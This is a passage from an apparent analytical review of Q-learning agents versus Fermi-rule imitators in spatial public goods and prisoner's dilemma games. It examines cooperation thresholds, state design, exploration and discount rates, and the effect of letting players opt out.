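The share of cooperators also changes differently over time under the two rules. Under the Fermi rule, it often falls at first, as isolated cooperators copy neighbouring defectors, then recovers as the surviving clusters of cooperators grow. Researchers often treat this fall and recovery as a sign of network reciprocity. Among the Q-learning agents, the share declined from about one half, then levelled off without recovering.

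Several later papers report the same lack of clusters. *PPO-ACT* (2025), which uses Q-learning as a benchmark for another algorithm, describes random mixtures of cooperators and defectors. *GRPO-GCC* (2025) reports no noticeable clustering among its Q-learners. Xie and Szolnoki (2025), in *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol*, found no large clusters in a game where reputation affects both contributions and payoffs. These papers differ in many details, so the pattern does not seem to depend on one setup. The lack of clusters also makes sense because a learner does not copy its neighbour's action. But some learning rules do produce clusters. In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which clusters of cooperators grew as the discount factor rose. The players used deep Q-networks, which replace the Q-table with a neural network.

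Even in the 2024 runs, contributors cannot be scattered entirely at random. Zheng and colleagues found that contributors' average reward started below that of withholders but later overtook it, which they take as a sign that contributing brings higher payoffs. However, at r = 3.32, a player who contributes in a given round always earns 0.34 less than it would have earned by withholding. Contributors can therefore earn more on average only if they have more contributing neighbours than withholders do. The difference has to exceed 5/r − 1, or about half a neighbour.

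If contributors were scattered at random, there would be no such difference, and they would earn 0.34 less. Adjacent players must therefore contribute in the same round more often than by chance, perhaps in pairs or small groups too short-lived to show up as clusters. The learners seem to get some of the benefit that copiers get from clustering, but without copying.

### Problems with the explanation

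The lower threshold does not depend on the proposed mechanism being right, and there are reasons to doubt parts of it.

One problem is that a player's contribution cannot improve its next state, which the Q-learning update uses to estimate future reward. All learners act at once, and the next state records what the player's neighbours did in that same round, before they could respond to the contribution.

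The neighbours cannot respond to a contribution until the next round, and often it does not change their state. A neighbour's state changes only if exactly one or two of its other three neighbours also contribute, which happens about 27 per cent of the time if 10 per cent of players contribute at random. A contribution also raises the neighbours' rewards, but this reinforces whatever they did in that round, including withholding.

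A learner can still learn to associate contributing with better neighbourhoods if it contributes several rounds in a row. The response to its first contribution then arrives while it is contributing again, so the update adds the benefit to the value of contributing. This would not happen after a single exploratory contribution. So if foresight sustains cooperation here, it probably works through runs of contributions.

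A newer study from the same research group reports different conditions under which learners cooperate. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) placed learners on a 50 × 50 lattice, where they played a prisoner's dilemma with the same α, γ and ε. Each learner saw exactly how many of its neighbours cooperated, and its reward was its average payoff against them.

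The game has another name, but with four neighbours it is close to the one-group public goods game. In Ku and colleagues' version, each cooperating neighbour adds 0.275 to a player's payoff and cooperating costs the player 0.1, so the benefit is 2.75 times the cost. In the one-group public goods game, a contributing neighbour adds r/5 and contributing costs 1 − r/5, so the same ratio is r / (5 − r), which equals 2.75 at r = 3.67. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant does not change which action a Q-learner ends up preferring, apart from the influence of the starting values. The players therefore face the same incentives as in the 2024 game at r = 3.67, with five states instead of three.

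Ku and colleagues found that learners became steadily more inclined to cooperate as the share of cooperating neighbours rose, a pattern known as conditional cooperation. In the 2024 explanation, players instead contribute to escape from defectors.

The two findings can be partly reconciled. Most players have mostly defecting neighbours, so most contributions could come from such neighbourhoods even if each player there rarely contributes. But in that case, players are more likely contributing to keep existing cooperation going. Conditional cooperation would also explain why contributors have more contributing neighbours than withholders do, which must be true given the reward data. The 2024 study may have missed this because its state definition doesn't distinguish between one contributing neighbour and none.

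Zheng and colleagues also tracked the Q-table of one typical player, plotting the value of contributing minus the value of withholding in the state with more defectors. The difference fluctuated around zero. It was negative most of the time, so the player usually withheld, but when it turned positive, the player contributed. It was positive more often at r = 3.4 than at r = 3.32.

These crossings show that the learner's preference keeps changing, but they are weak evidence of foresight, because the algorithm can produce them without it. The algorithm updates only the entry for the action just taken. Suppose both entries are 1, r is 3.32 and no neighbour contributes. If the player contributes, the entry for contributing falls to 0.956. The player then withholds, which lowers the entry for withholding by 1 per cent each round. After five rounds that entry is below 0.956, and the player contributes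 again, although contributing has never led to a better neighbourhood.

This effect fades as the entries approach zero. If both start at 0.1, the player withholds for 43 rounds before it contributes again. The effect therefore cannot sustain cooperation unless rewards from contributing neighbours keep the values up. But it could explain some of the crossings, and a plot of one player's values is not enough to distinguish it from a learned preference for better neighbourhoods.

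### Memory and foresight

Zheng and colleagues also varied α and γ while holding r at 3.32. Cooperation survived only when α was small and γ was large, so that players retained what they had learned and gave weight to future rewards.

The effect of γ is the best evidence that future rewards matter. A player with γ = 0 estimates only the immediate reward, which contributing always lowers. With γ = 0.5, the state that follows contributing would have to be worth 0.67 more than the state that follows withholding, instead of 0.37. A low γ also shrinks the value of any lasting improvement, which makes this difference even harder to reach.

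The learning rate α determines how many past rounds count. At α = 0.1, the ten most recent updates make up about 65 per cent of an estimate, whereas at α = 0.9 the latest update makes up 90 per cent. The neighbours' actions vary from round to round, so an estimate based on one or two rounds mostly reflects chance, and a small average benefit from contributing would be hard to detect.

The map of α and γ covers only r = 3.32, which is 0.03 above the threshold for the default settings. It shows that 3.29 is the threshold for one favourable combination of α and γ, and that many other combinations have a higher threshold. Learners with other settings may well cooperate at a higher r.

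Results from other models also suggest that a high learning rate need not prevent cooperation. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used α = 0.75 and γ = 0.8, with learners whose only information about their neighbours came through their own payoffs. Cooperation persisted on a full lattice under conditions where, according to the paper, it quickly disappears among Fermi copiers. Xie and Szolnoki used α = 0.8 and report substantial cooperation, though reputation supports it in their game. Both models differ too much from the 2024 one to contradict it, but "a small α and a large γ" is not a general condition for cooperation among Q-learners.

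The comparison also depends on the copiers' noise level, K. Zheng and colleagues varied the learning parameters but tested copiers only at K = 0.1. One-group copiers do worse at K = 0.001, but some other value might suit them better. The network matters too. Takiguchi and Nemoto's one-group copiers on a random network kept some cooperation down to r = 2.5, which is below the learners' threshold on the square lattice. A fair comparison would require testing learners on the random network as well, but the result shows that the copiers' poor performance owes a lot to the square lattice.

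### A lower threshold and a higher level

Between r = 3.29 and r = 4.59, copiers do not cooperate at all, so learners cooperate more than copiers even if few learners contribute. At r = 3.32, the state with more defectors dominates after the initial decline. If more than half of the players are in that state, and contributors are spread roughly at random, then fewer than about 39 per cent of players contribute, and possibly far fewer.

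The benefit to the population depends on that share. Each contribution creates a net r − 1 units of value, so if 10 per cent of players contribute at r = 3.32, the average player earns 0.23 per round, compared with 2.32 under full cooperation. Cooperation can therefore survive just above the threshold while the population misses most of the possible benefit.

Above r = 4.59, both rules sustain some cooperation, and the ranking could change. Under the Fermi rule, cooperation rises quickly with r. The share of cooperators is already about 13 per cent at r = 4.60, and it approached 100 per cent at around r = 5 in the simulations of Flores and colleagues. Cooperation under Q-learning starts at a much lower r, but it may not stay higher than under the Fermi rule as r approaches 5. The thresholds therefore don't show which rule yields more cooperation at a given r, which requires comparing the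 two curves at that r.

Learners also take longer than copiers to reach their final level of cooperation. Zheng and colleagues noticed this in their runs and discarded 500,000 rounds before measuring cooperation for the map of α and γ. Ku and colleagues ran their simulations for two million rounds, whereas Flores and colleagues ran their copiers for 100,000 steps. Stopping the learners too early would overstate their cooperation near the threshold.

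### The missing five-group comparison

The Q-learners in the 2024 study count payoffs from only one group. The Fermi imitators must have done the same, because their threshold of 4.59 matches the known one-group value. The comparison is therefore fair, but only for one-group payoffs, which favor imitators least.

With five-group payoffs and K = 0.5, the copiers' threshold is only 3.74. The learners' threshold of 3.29 is still lower, but the two are not directly comparable, because the learners' threshold may also change when they count payoffs from all five groups.

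There is reason to expect it to rise. Dividing the five-group payoff by five does not change what a Q-learner ends up preferring. On that scale, contributing lowers the player's own payoff by 1 − r/5, as it does with one group, but a nearest neighbour's contribution adds only 2r/25 instead of r/5, which is 40 per cent as much. The rest of the payoff from others comes from eight players further away, whose actions are not part of the learner's state and who do not see what the learner does. If learners contribute because their neighbours may respond, five-group payoffs weaken their incentive to do so.

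A rough calculation indicates the size of this effect. At r = 3.29 with one-group payoffs, a contributing neighbour is worth 1.92 times the cost of contributing. With five-group payoffs, r has to be 4.14 for a nearest neighbour to reach the same ratio. If this ratio alone determined the threshold, learners would need a higher r than copiers, reversing the ranking. The estimate ignores responses that reach the player through neighbours of neighbours, so the real threshold could be lower. It does show that the one-group result cannot be assumed to hold with five-group payoffs.

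Some later papers run both rules with five-group payoffs, but only as benchmarks for new algorithms and each at a single value of r. In *GRPO-GCC*, at r = 4.0, Q-learners settled near 41 per cent cooperation, while Fermi imitators stayed below 60 per cent. *PPO-ACT* reports about 42 per cent for Q-learning at the same r. In *MAPPO-LCR*, at r = 4.4, Fermi imitators also cooperated more than Q-learners.

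These runs suggest that copiers can reach the higher level when all five groups count. They do not show which rule has the lower threshold, because every run used an r well above the copiers' 3.74. If 41 per cent is a settled level, the learners' threshold must be below 4.0, and the estimate of 4.14 is too high. However, the runs in *GRPO-GCC* start with half of the players cooperating, so the 41 per cent could also reflect slow learners early in a decline.

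Other extensions change too many other parts of the model to fill the gap. Xie and Szolnoki count all five groups, but the amount a cooperator contributes depends on the reputation of the group's central player and on how many members cooperate. Reputation also adds to each player's payoff. Their learners see only their own last action and keep two Q-tables, one to select the best next action and the other to estimate its value. This corrects ordinary Q-learning's tendency to overestimate future rewards, which arises because it always uses the highest of several uncertain estimates. The paper compares this algorithm with ordinary Q-learning, but we can infer little from its results about how either one behaves in the ordinary game.

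Li and colleagues stay closer to the ordinary game, but their learners also count only one group. The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues also cites two 2025 papers on spatial public goods games. It places the paper by Kang and colleagues, on neighbour-aware learning, among studies of neighbour influence, and the paper by Yang, Zhao and Wang, on learning with environmental feedback, among models that combine Q-learning with the Fermi rule. A population that uses both rules can show whether they work well together, but not which would sustain cooperation at a lower r on its own.

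## How much a Q-learner needs to see

A Q-learner can respond only to what its state records about its neighbours. The three-state learners of Zheng and colleagues start to cooperate at an r of about 3.29. Learners whose state records only their own last action usually stop cooperating. Those whose state records exactly how many players contributed in each group can cooperate at a lower r than the three-state learners. But more detail does not always help, and few studies change what the state records without also changing the game.

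### Learners who see only themselves

A self-regarding learner's table has two rows, one for having contributed last time and one for having withheld. Apart from exploration, these rows allow only four ways of playing at any time: always contribute, always withhold, repeat the last action, or switch every round. None of them depends on the neighbours' actions, so a contribution cannot prompt the neighbours to contribute in return. Each contribution lowers the player's payoff by 1 − r/5 and earns nothing later, so even a learner that weights future payoffs heavily should end up withholding.

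In *Synergistic effects of adaptive reward and reinforcement learning rules on cooperation*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2023) also found in simulations that self-regarding Q-learners failed to prevent the collapse of cooperation in the ordinary public goods game. Cooperation rose significantly when the researchers added an adaptive reward, which adjusts as the game goes on. It was highest at one particular cost of providing the reward.

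This remedy changes the incentives but gives the learners no more information. A bonus of more than 1 − r/5 per contribution, or 0.2 at r = 4, would make contributing the better choice in every round, and a learner could discover that without seeing its neighbours. But with such a bonus, the population no longer faces the dilemma.

In *Incorporating social payoff into reinforcement learning promotes cooperation*, Fan, Song and colleagues also keep the self-regarding state and change the reward, adding a social payoff in a spatial prisoner's dilemma. They write that in most studies Q-learning failed to sustain cooperation in well-mixed populations and on networks where all players have similar numbers of neighbours. That may be fair for self-regarding learners, but the three-state learners on the square lattice are a counterexample.

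Self-regarding learners have trouble in other games too. In the minority game, where players choose between two options and those on the less popular side win, early self-regarding learners produced large and persistent swings. In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues attribute these swings to the state, which contained no information about the others' choices and so gave players too little to coordinate on.

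Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, report what looks like an exception. Cooperation among their self-regarding learners stayed low on a full lattice, but it survived even a strong temptation to defect. They explain that players learn that nobody earns anything if everyone defects. A simpler reason may be that a player facing a defector in their version of the game earns 0 whether it cooperates or defects, so a learner among defectors has no reason to prefer either action. In a public goods game, a lone contributor loses 1 − r/5, so this kind of cooperation should not carry over.

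Mangold and colleagues also left some sites on the lattice empty, and cooperation rose as they emptied more of them. When 90% of sites were empty, many players had no neighbours and chose at random, which pushed the share of cooperators towards one half. A high share of cooperators among learners can therefore simply reflect random choices by players who have no neighbours to learn from.

### A separate memory for each group

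Li and colleagues gave their learners much more information. They set the game on a hypergraph, where each link, called a hyperedge, can join any number of players rather than just two. Here each hyperedge is one of the usual groups of five on the lattice.

The hypergraph matters because it lets players act separately in each group. In the three-state model, a player takes one action per round. In Li and colleagues' model, players choose an action for each group, and their ten states describe what happened in that group in the previous round. If a player contributes to a group, the other four members see this in their count for that group and can respond there in the next round.

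As r grows, cooperation among these learners jumps twice, from none to a medium level at r/5 of about 0.534 (r = 2.67), and then to a high level at about 0.803 (r = 4.02). Fermi copiers in the same study need an r/5 of about 0.96 (r = 4.80), the same value Zheng and colleagues give for synchronous copiers.

At the first rise, the player loses 0.47 units on each contribution, compared with 0.34 at the threshold of the three-state learners. The larger state could explain the difference, but so could the ten-state learners' ability to reward one group and withhold from another, which the three-state learners lack. No run separates the two changes.

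#### The chessboard pattern

Li and colleagues found that contributors and withholders tended to alternate across the lattice like the squares of a chessboard. This pattern helps the first rise in cooperation and hinders the second. The payoffs suggest why. In a perfect chessboard, all four neighbours of a withholder contribute and all four neighbours of a contributor withhold. If players act the same way in all their groups, they earn:

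| | r = 2.67 | r = 4.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Withholder in the chessboard | 2.14 | 3.22 |
| Contributor in the chessboard | −0.47 | −0.20 |
| Average over the chessboard | 0.84 | 1.51 |
| Any player if everyone contributes | 1.67 | 3.02 |
| Any player if nobody contributes | 0 | 0 |

At r = 2.67, the average player earns 0.84 in the chessboard and nothing when everyone defects. So a population can gain a lot from cooperation without everyone contributing at once. A player who always contributed would lose by it, but players who took turns would each average 0.84.

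At r = 4.02, the same chessboard pattern hinders full cooperation. A withholder in it earns 3.22, more than the 3.02 it would earn if everyone contributed. For everyone to contribute, half of the players would have to give up the highest payoff in the game.

Players using Fermi imitation could not sustain this chessboard pattern. Each contributor has only withholders to copy, and they all earn far more, so contributors would switch almost as soon as they compared payoffs. Cooperation under imitation depends on clusters of contributors, and a chessboard pattern has none.

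The pattern also appears outside the hypergraph. In *Interaction state Q-learning promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) linked the state to the neighbours' strategies and gave learners information about the neighbours' payoffs. The payoff information raised cooperation significantly, and a chessboard appeared when the strength of its influence was right. However, these learners need to know what others earn, and critics object to the Fermi rule because it has the same requirement.

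#### Why far sight and little exploration help

Li and colleagues also analysed the first rise in cooperation mathematically. They found that players who look far ahead and explore little are more likely to return one another's cooperation, which helps cooperation emerge. A rough calculation shows how looking ahead and exploring little can each have this effect.

Suppose two members of a group contribute and the other three withhold. Each contributor earns 2r/5 − 1 per round. Suppose also that if either of them stops, the other notices and stops in the next round. A player who stops then earns r/5 once and nothing afterwards. A player who continues earns 2r/5 − 1 in every round, and with future rewards discounted by γ this adds up to (2r/5 − 1) / (1 − γ). Continuing is worth more if

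r > 5 / (1 + γ).

With γ = 0, r has to exceed 5, the point where contributing raises a player's own payoff within a single round. The threshold falls to 3.33 with γ = 0.5 and to 2.63 with γ = 0.9.

Exploration raises the required r because a random action can end the arrangement, which gives players less reason to protect it. If one random switch by any of the five members ends the arrangement, it survives each round with probability (1 − ε/2)⁵, and γ in the formula is multiplied by that probability. With γ = 0.9, the required r is 2.66 at ε = 0.01 and 2.95 at ε = 0.1.

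The simulated rise comes at 2.67. Such a close match must be partly luck, since real learners do not always stop at the first interruption and can start again afterwards. Still, it suggests that cooperation begins to rise roughly where two contributors in a group can support each other.

Larger sets of contributors could do so at a lower r. By the same reasoning, three who stop together need an r of only 1.79. But at intermediate r, cooperation among these learners collapses before it recovers, so it must restart from random contributions. At ε = 0.01, two members of a given group contribute at random in the same round about once in 4,000 rounds, and three do so about once in 800,000.

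### Changing the state and keeping the game

To isolate the effect of information, an experiment has to keep the game fixed and vary only the state. Barbosa, in *Learning Dynamics in Populations of Actor-Critic Agents*, did this for single groups of five, without a lattice, at r = 2. The learners used SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the player takes next instead of the best available one. They came in four types:

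| What the learner knows about the last round | States |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Its own action and what most of the others did | 4 |
| How many of the five players contributed | 6 |
| Its own action and how many of the five contributed | 12 |

Two of the twelve states cannot occur (for instance, a player cannot have contributed if nobody did), which leaves the same ten as in the hypergraph study. Each group learned for 20,000 rounds, and Barbosa then measured how often its members contributed.

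With epsilon-greedy choice, the four-state learners cooperated far more than learners with no state information. The six-state learners cooperated less than the four-state ones, which surprised Barbosa. Their larger table does not strictly contain more information, because it includes the total but not whether the learner contributed to it.

Cooperation among the four-state learners also varied with the exploration rate, ε, from below 10 per cent to almost 80 per cent. Low values of ε produced the most cooperation, which fits the hypergraph result. But at ε = 0.0001, the lowest rate for which Barbosa reports how often players changed strategy, a player explores about twice in 20,000 rounds, so some players may keep cooperating because they have barely tried anything else.

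Barbosa therefore looked for a way of choosing that kept cooperation high without suppressing exploration, and an actor-critic method worked best. In this method, a player keeps a probability of contributing for each state and adjusts it using its estimates of what actions are worth. With this method the twelve-state learners came out on top, at about 80 per cent cooperation. Their average probabilities of contributing were:

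| Contributors in the last round | If the player was one of them | If the player withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.60 | – |

At r = 2, two contributors lose 0.2 each, three gain 0.2 each and four gain 0.6 each, so several players have to start contributing together rather than build up from a pair. When nobody has contributed, each learner has learned to contribute with probability 0.58, so exactly four of the five do so in about 24 per cent of attempts. If fewer than four contribute, they mostly give up within a few rounds and the group tries again.

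Once four players contribute, all four almost always continue, and the fifth almost never joins them. When all five contribute, each continues with probability only 0.60, so full cooperation does not last. The group therefore tends to settle at four contributors, who each earn 0.6 per round, and one free-rider, who earns 1.6. This matches the overall cooperation level of 80 per cent. Individual learners differ from these averages, but the averages alone are enough to produce that level.

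Barbosa calls the first step a recovery mechanism and notes that players can learn it only if they can distinguish a group with no contributors from a group with one or two. Neither the four-state learners nor the three-state learners on the lattice make that distinction. So a single well-chosen distinction can matter more than the size of the table. The twelve-state table's advantage appeared only with the actor-critic method, so the best way to define the state also depends on how the player chooses actions.

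### Watching more neighbours

Ku and colleagues gave each learner between 1 and 12 neighbours in a prisoner's dilemma. A learner with k neighbours observes how many of them cooperated, so its Q-table has k + 1 rows. On the square lattice, cooperation rose with k up to three neighbours and then declined.

Ku and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between having enough information and being able to use it. With one neighbour, learners defected persistently, and nearly all cooperation came from exploration. With three, they cooperated for about 6 rounds at a time and defected for about 15. With twelve, they typically cooperated for only one round before defecting again. They also changed action in about 14 per cent of rounds, far more often than exploration alone would cause. Ku and colleagues take this as a sign that learners with too many states never form a stable policy.

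Results with other learning rates support this account. A higher α lowered the peak at small k but raised cooperation at large k, where faster learning helps most because players visit many states too rarely to learn much about them. The discount factor γ had a stronger effect, and cooperation became negligible at every k when γ was 0.7 or lower.

But k also changes the game. Ku and colleagues average payoffs over neighbours, so cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 per round at any k, while each cooperating neighbour adds 1.1/k. The total available from neighbours stays the same, but a player has less influence over each neighbour as k grows, because the player makes up a smaller part of what that neighbour sees and earns. A player accounts for a quarter of a neighbour's count when k is four and a twelfth when k is twelve. Cooperation could therefore decline at large k because neighbours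 respond less, even if every player learned perfectly.

Cooperation may also be low at small k because a player's neighbours often aren't watching it. Each player draws its own neighbours at random from the nearest sites, so the chance that a player's neighbour has also drawn that player is only one in four with k = 1, one half with k = 2 and three in four with k = 3. A player whose neighbour isn't watching cannot get anything in return for cooperating, however much information it has. One partner can evidently be enough if it responds. In their review, Zheng and colleagues describe two Q-learners that play only each other and reach high cooperation, even with a dilemma twice as strong (b = 0.2 instead of 0.1). These learners use win-stay, lose-shift, which keeps an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

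One-way links cannot be the whole explanation. Ku and colleagues also used scale-free networks, where all links are mutual, most players have few neighbours, and a few hubs have very many. Cooperation there peaked among players with four neighbours. This result compares players within the same population rather than one whole population with another. However, players with many links differ from those with few in more than the information they have.

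#### Hubs that defect

The hubs in these networks hardly cooperated. When players copy their neighbours instead, hubs usually cooperate and sustain cooperation in the rest of the network. Ku and colleagues take this difference as evidence that the two rules sustain cooperation by different mechanisms.

Part of the difference may come from how payoffs are counted. Copiers imitate a cooperating hub mainly because it plays so many games, which earns it a lot when payoffs are summed over neighbours. Averaging payoffs removes that advantage. A fair comparison would run copiers with averaged payoffs on the same networks.

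Information overload also does not easily explain the hubs' behaviour. Learners with twelve neighbours on the lattice switched actions erratically, whereas the hubs defected for very long stretches, which looks like a settled policy. One possible reason is that averaging over many neighbours makes a hub's payoff less variable, so the cost of cooperating is easier to detect. If each neighbour cooperates independently a quarter of the time, the payoff from 3 neighbours has a standard deviation of about 0.28, large enough to obscure a cost of 0.1. With 100 neighbours, the standard deviation falls to about 0.05. A hub would then learn quickly that defecting gives a higher immediate payoff, but any later response from its neighbours would still be hard to trace to its own action.

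#### From pairs to groups

The peak at three or four neighbours does not directly give the best group size for public goods, because group size also changes the incentive to contribute. With k neighbours, a group has k + 1 members, and contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 1 − r/(k + 1). At r = 4, this is 0.2 with four neighbours, 0.56 with eight and 0.69 with twelve. Cooperation would probably fall as groups grew even if information had no effect. Researchers could keep r/(k + 1) constant, but full cooperation would then yield a higher payoff in larger groups, so the incentives would still change.

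The difficulty with rarely visited states should carry over, since it comes from the Q-table, not the game. A learner that counts contributors exactly needs one more row for each extra group member, and remembering its own action as well doubles the number of rows. A coarser state, such as the three-way comparison of contributors and withholders, avoids this growth but can merge situations that call for different actions. Ten states were evidently not too many for groups of five in the hypergraph study, although those learners had extremely long runs to fill their tables.

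### What the name Q-learning leaves open

The term "Q-learning" specifies how a player updates its estimates but not what the player can see, which can decide whether cooperation survives at a given r. At r = 3 with payoffs from one group, the ten-state learners on the hypergraph are past their first rise in cooperation and cooperate at a medium level, while the three-state learners are still below their threshold. Self-regarding learners have nothing in their state that would let them reciprocate a contribution. One researcher could therefore correctly report that Q-learning beats the Fermi rule at this r, and another that both rules fail.

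A comparison therefore has to specify what the state contains, along with α, γ and ε. It also has to specify whether a player takes one action for all its groups or decides separately in each, because this determines whether others can respond to a contribution in the group where it was made. If the reward includes bonuses or social payoffs, which can make self-regarding learners cooperate, the Fermi imitators have to receive them too.

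In models of human behaviour, the state is also an assumption about what people notice and remember. Zheng and colleagues argue in their review that most studies pay too little attention to the state, and that people differ in what they can find out and how they process it. They also describe a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which varying only the players' information changed the outcomes considerably, with the richest dynamics when the two players had different information. Most lattice studies give every player the same view, so we can infer little from their thresholds about populations in which only some players watch their neighbours.

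## When players may opt out

In the games described so far, every player has to take part. Some versions add a third choice, leaving the game for a small fixed income. Researchers call players who do this loners. *Volunteering as Red Queen mechanism for co-operation in public goods games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) showed that with this option cooperators and defectors coexist, even if players are anonymous and cannot punish or reward each other. This held under very different assumptions about how the population is arranged and how players revise their choices. On the lattice, the option lowers the survival threshold to about r = 2 for both Fermi copiers and Q-learners.

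### Three choices in a circle

Loners take no share of the pool. If n players take part and N_C of them contribute, a cooperator earns r × N_C / n − 1 and a defector earns r × N_C / n. A loner earns 1 in both lattice studies discussed below.

A player's best choice depends on what the others do. Among cooperators, a player does best by defecting. Once everyone defects, the pool is empty and participants earn nothing, so it is better to leave. Once most players have left, the remaining groups are small, and contributing can bring a net gain. A contributor in a group of n gets back r/n of each unit, which is more than one unit if n is smaller than r. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, an online guide to the model, gives this as the condition for cooperators to recover. Cooperators also earn more than loners when r is above 2, because each member of an all-cooperator group earns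 r − 1.

Defectors beat cooperators, loners (players who opt out) beat defectors, and cooperators beat loners, as in rock-paper-scissors. Researchers call this cyclic dominance. In a well-mixed population, the shares of the three strategies oscillate when r is above 2, according to *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014). On a regular lattice, the overall shares stay constant, although individual players keep switching strategies.

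### Copiers and travelling waves

Szabó and Hauert studied the voluntary game on lattices of 400 to 2,000 players a side, with players imitating each other by the Fermi rule. The other settings matched their ordinary game, with payoffs from one group and K = 0.1. A group's only participant received the loner's income.

Below r = 2, only loners survived, since even full cooperation yields less than opting out. All three strategies coexisted between r = 2 and r = 4.6005. Above that, loners died out, leaving the ordinary game of cooperators and defectors. Cooperators need an r of at least 4.526 to survive in the ordinary game, so across most of the range where all three strategies coexisted, they survived only because players could opt out.

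In the middle range, cooperators moved across the lattice in waves. *The Physics of Loners*, a news article from the American Physical Society, describes how defectors erode a wave on one side while loners who start cooperating extend it on the other. Close to r = 2, defectors were rare and formed small islands among the cooperators. Cooperators and loners held equal shares, in regions that grew as r approached 2.

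The cycle breaks if one strategy disappears. When the lattice was too small, the last defectors sometimes died out by chance, and cooperators then took over completely. To study the mixture near r = 2, Szabó and Hauert needed very large lattices and carefully prepared starting states. In some runs, they prepared the state by gradually lowering r to the target value.

In the middle range, raising r reduced the share of loners from about half to zero but changed the share of cooperators much less, so defectors must have replaced most of the loners. Szabó and Hauert conclude that volunteering cannot stabilise cooperation, but that it stops defectors from taking over and keeps cooperation at a substantial level.

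### Learners who can leave

Zheng and colleagues gave their neighbour-aware Q-learners the same option and kept the lattice and learning settings of their compulsory game. The learners' three states were still based only on a comparison of cooperators with defectors, and did not include the number of neighbours who were loners.

The survival threshold fell from 3.29 in the compulsory game to about 2.02, and loners dominated below the new threshold. Defectors made up roughly a fifth of the population or less at every r. Cooperators became the largest group at r = 3.32, just above the compulsory game's threshold.

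The payoffs at r = 2.11 show the incentives near the threshold:

| Four neighbours | What the learner sees | Cooperate | Defect | Opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 loners | Equally many | 1.11 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 cooperator, 3 loners | More cooperators | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1 |
| 4 cooperators | More cooperators | 1.11 | 1.69 | 1 |
| 2 cooperators, 2 defectors | Equally many | 0.27 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 4 defectors | More defectors | −0.58 | 0 | 1 |

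The choice with the highest payoff is defecting among four cooperators, opting out among four defectors, and cooperating among four loners. Opting out is already the best choice among two cooperators and two defectors, so players have a reason to leave well before defectors take over.

In a run at r = 2.11, the learners started with random actions. If the three actions are equally common and randomly placed, cooperators earn 0.37 on average, defectors 0.74 and loners 1. More and more learners therefore opted out. After about 10,000 rounds, opting out was the most common choice in all three states and defectors had almost disappeared. Cooperating then earned more than opting out, and cooperators recovered until they were about as common as loners.

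Few learners defect, even though defecting among four cooperators still yields a payoff of 1.69. Zheng and colleagues explain that players opt out from time to time, which keeps defectors from spreading. Their results with other learning settings support this, since at r = 2.11 defectors remained rare at every combination of α and γ, even where cooperation failed. The option to leave was therefore enough to keep defection low, but cooperation also required a small α and a large γ.

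A small α may matter because opting out is a safe choice. Suppose a learner ignores future rewards and values cooperating at 1.11 and opting out at 1. It cooperates next to two cooperators and two defectors and earns 0.27. With α = 0.1, its estimate for cooperating falls to 1.03, and it keeps cooperating. With α = 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.69, and it opts out. After that, it tries cooperating again in that state only by random exploration, about once in 300 rounds. In the compulsory game, the estimate for defecting can fall until cooperating looks better again, but a loner's income never falls.

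### A higher return with less cooperation

Between r = 2.13 and r = 2.50, raising r reduced cooperation among the learners. Loners stayed at about half the population, while defectors replaced some of the cooperators. This is surprising because a higher r makes cooperating more attractive relative to both alternatives, whatever the neighbours do. Its payoff minus that of defecting is r/n − 1, which rises with r, and the payoff from opting out is fixed.

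Zheng and colleagues attribute the dip in cooperation to learners who waver between defecting and opting out. Between r = 2.15 and r = 2.49, they found little change in how often opting out brings the highest immediate payoff. Over the same range, the learned value of defecting rises above that of opting out, and the gap grows with r. They argue that the wavering makes neighbours' surroundings harder to predict, which makes estimates of future reward less reliable. Cooperation suffers because it depends on those estimates.

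The effect of the discount factor γ fits this account. At r = 2.05 and r = 2.66, on either side of the dip, cooperation kept rising as players gave more weight to the future. Inside the dip, cooperation was highest at an intermediate γ. Looking far ahead seems to stop helping where the future is hard to predict, but this doesn't show that wavering between defecting and opting out is the cause.

The payoffs help explain why the dip ends at r = 2.5. A defector with two cooperators and two defectors as neighbours earns 2r/5, which equals the loner's income of 1 when r = 2.5. Above that value, opting out is no longer the best choice in that neighbourhood, and the share of loners starts to fall. The dip starts at r = 2.13, but the best immediate choice in each possible neighbourhood is the same for every r between 2 and 2.5, so the start must come from how the players learn and respond to one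 another.

The learners' limited view of their neighbours could contribute to the dip. They cannot tell four loners from two cooperators and two defectors, because both cases count as "equally many". Cooperating is the best choice in the first case and the worst in the second. A run with a state that separates these cases would show whether the dip depends on the learners' confusing them. But a coarse view of the neighbours cannot explain every such irregularity. *Exploring cooperative evolution with tunable payoff's loners using reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that the share of defectors also changes nonlinearly with r among self-regarding learners, who see nothing of their neighbours.

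### The cycle without the waves

Zheng and colleagues saw no travelling waves in their snapshots of the voluntary game at r = 3.32. Their introduction says that cyclic dominance disappears under Q-learning, but they later use it to explain why no action takes over. Defectors can invade a population of cooperators, loners can invade defectors, and cooperators can invade loners. The later statement is correct, because this cycle follows from the payoffs and holds for every r between 2 and 5, whichever rule players use. One learner's estimates for the three actions also kept changing order after the share of players choosing each action had settled.

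The waves probably vanish because learners don't need to copy an action from a neighbour. Under the Fermi rule, an action can spread only to adjacent players, so a region of cooperators has a border that moves across the lattice. A learner can switch to any action on its own, so each player can go through the three actions in turn without a moving border forming.

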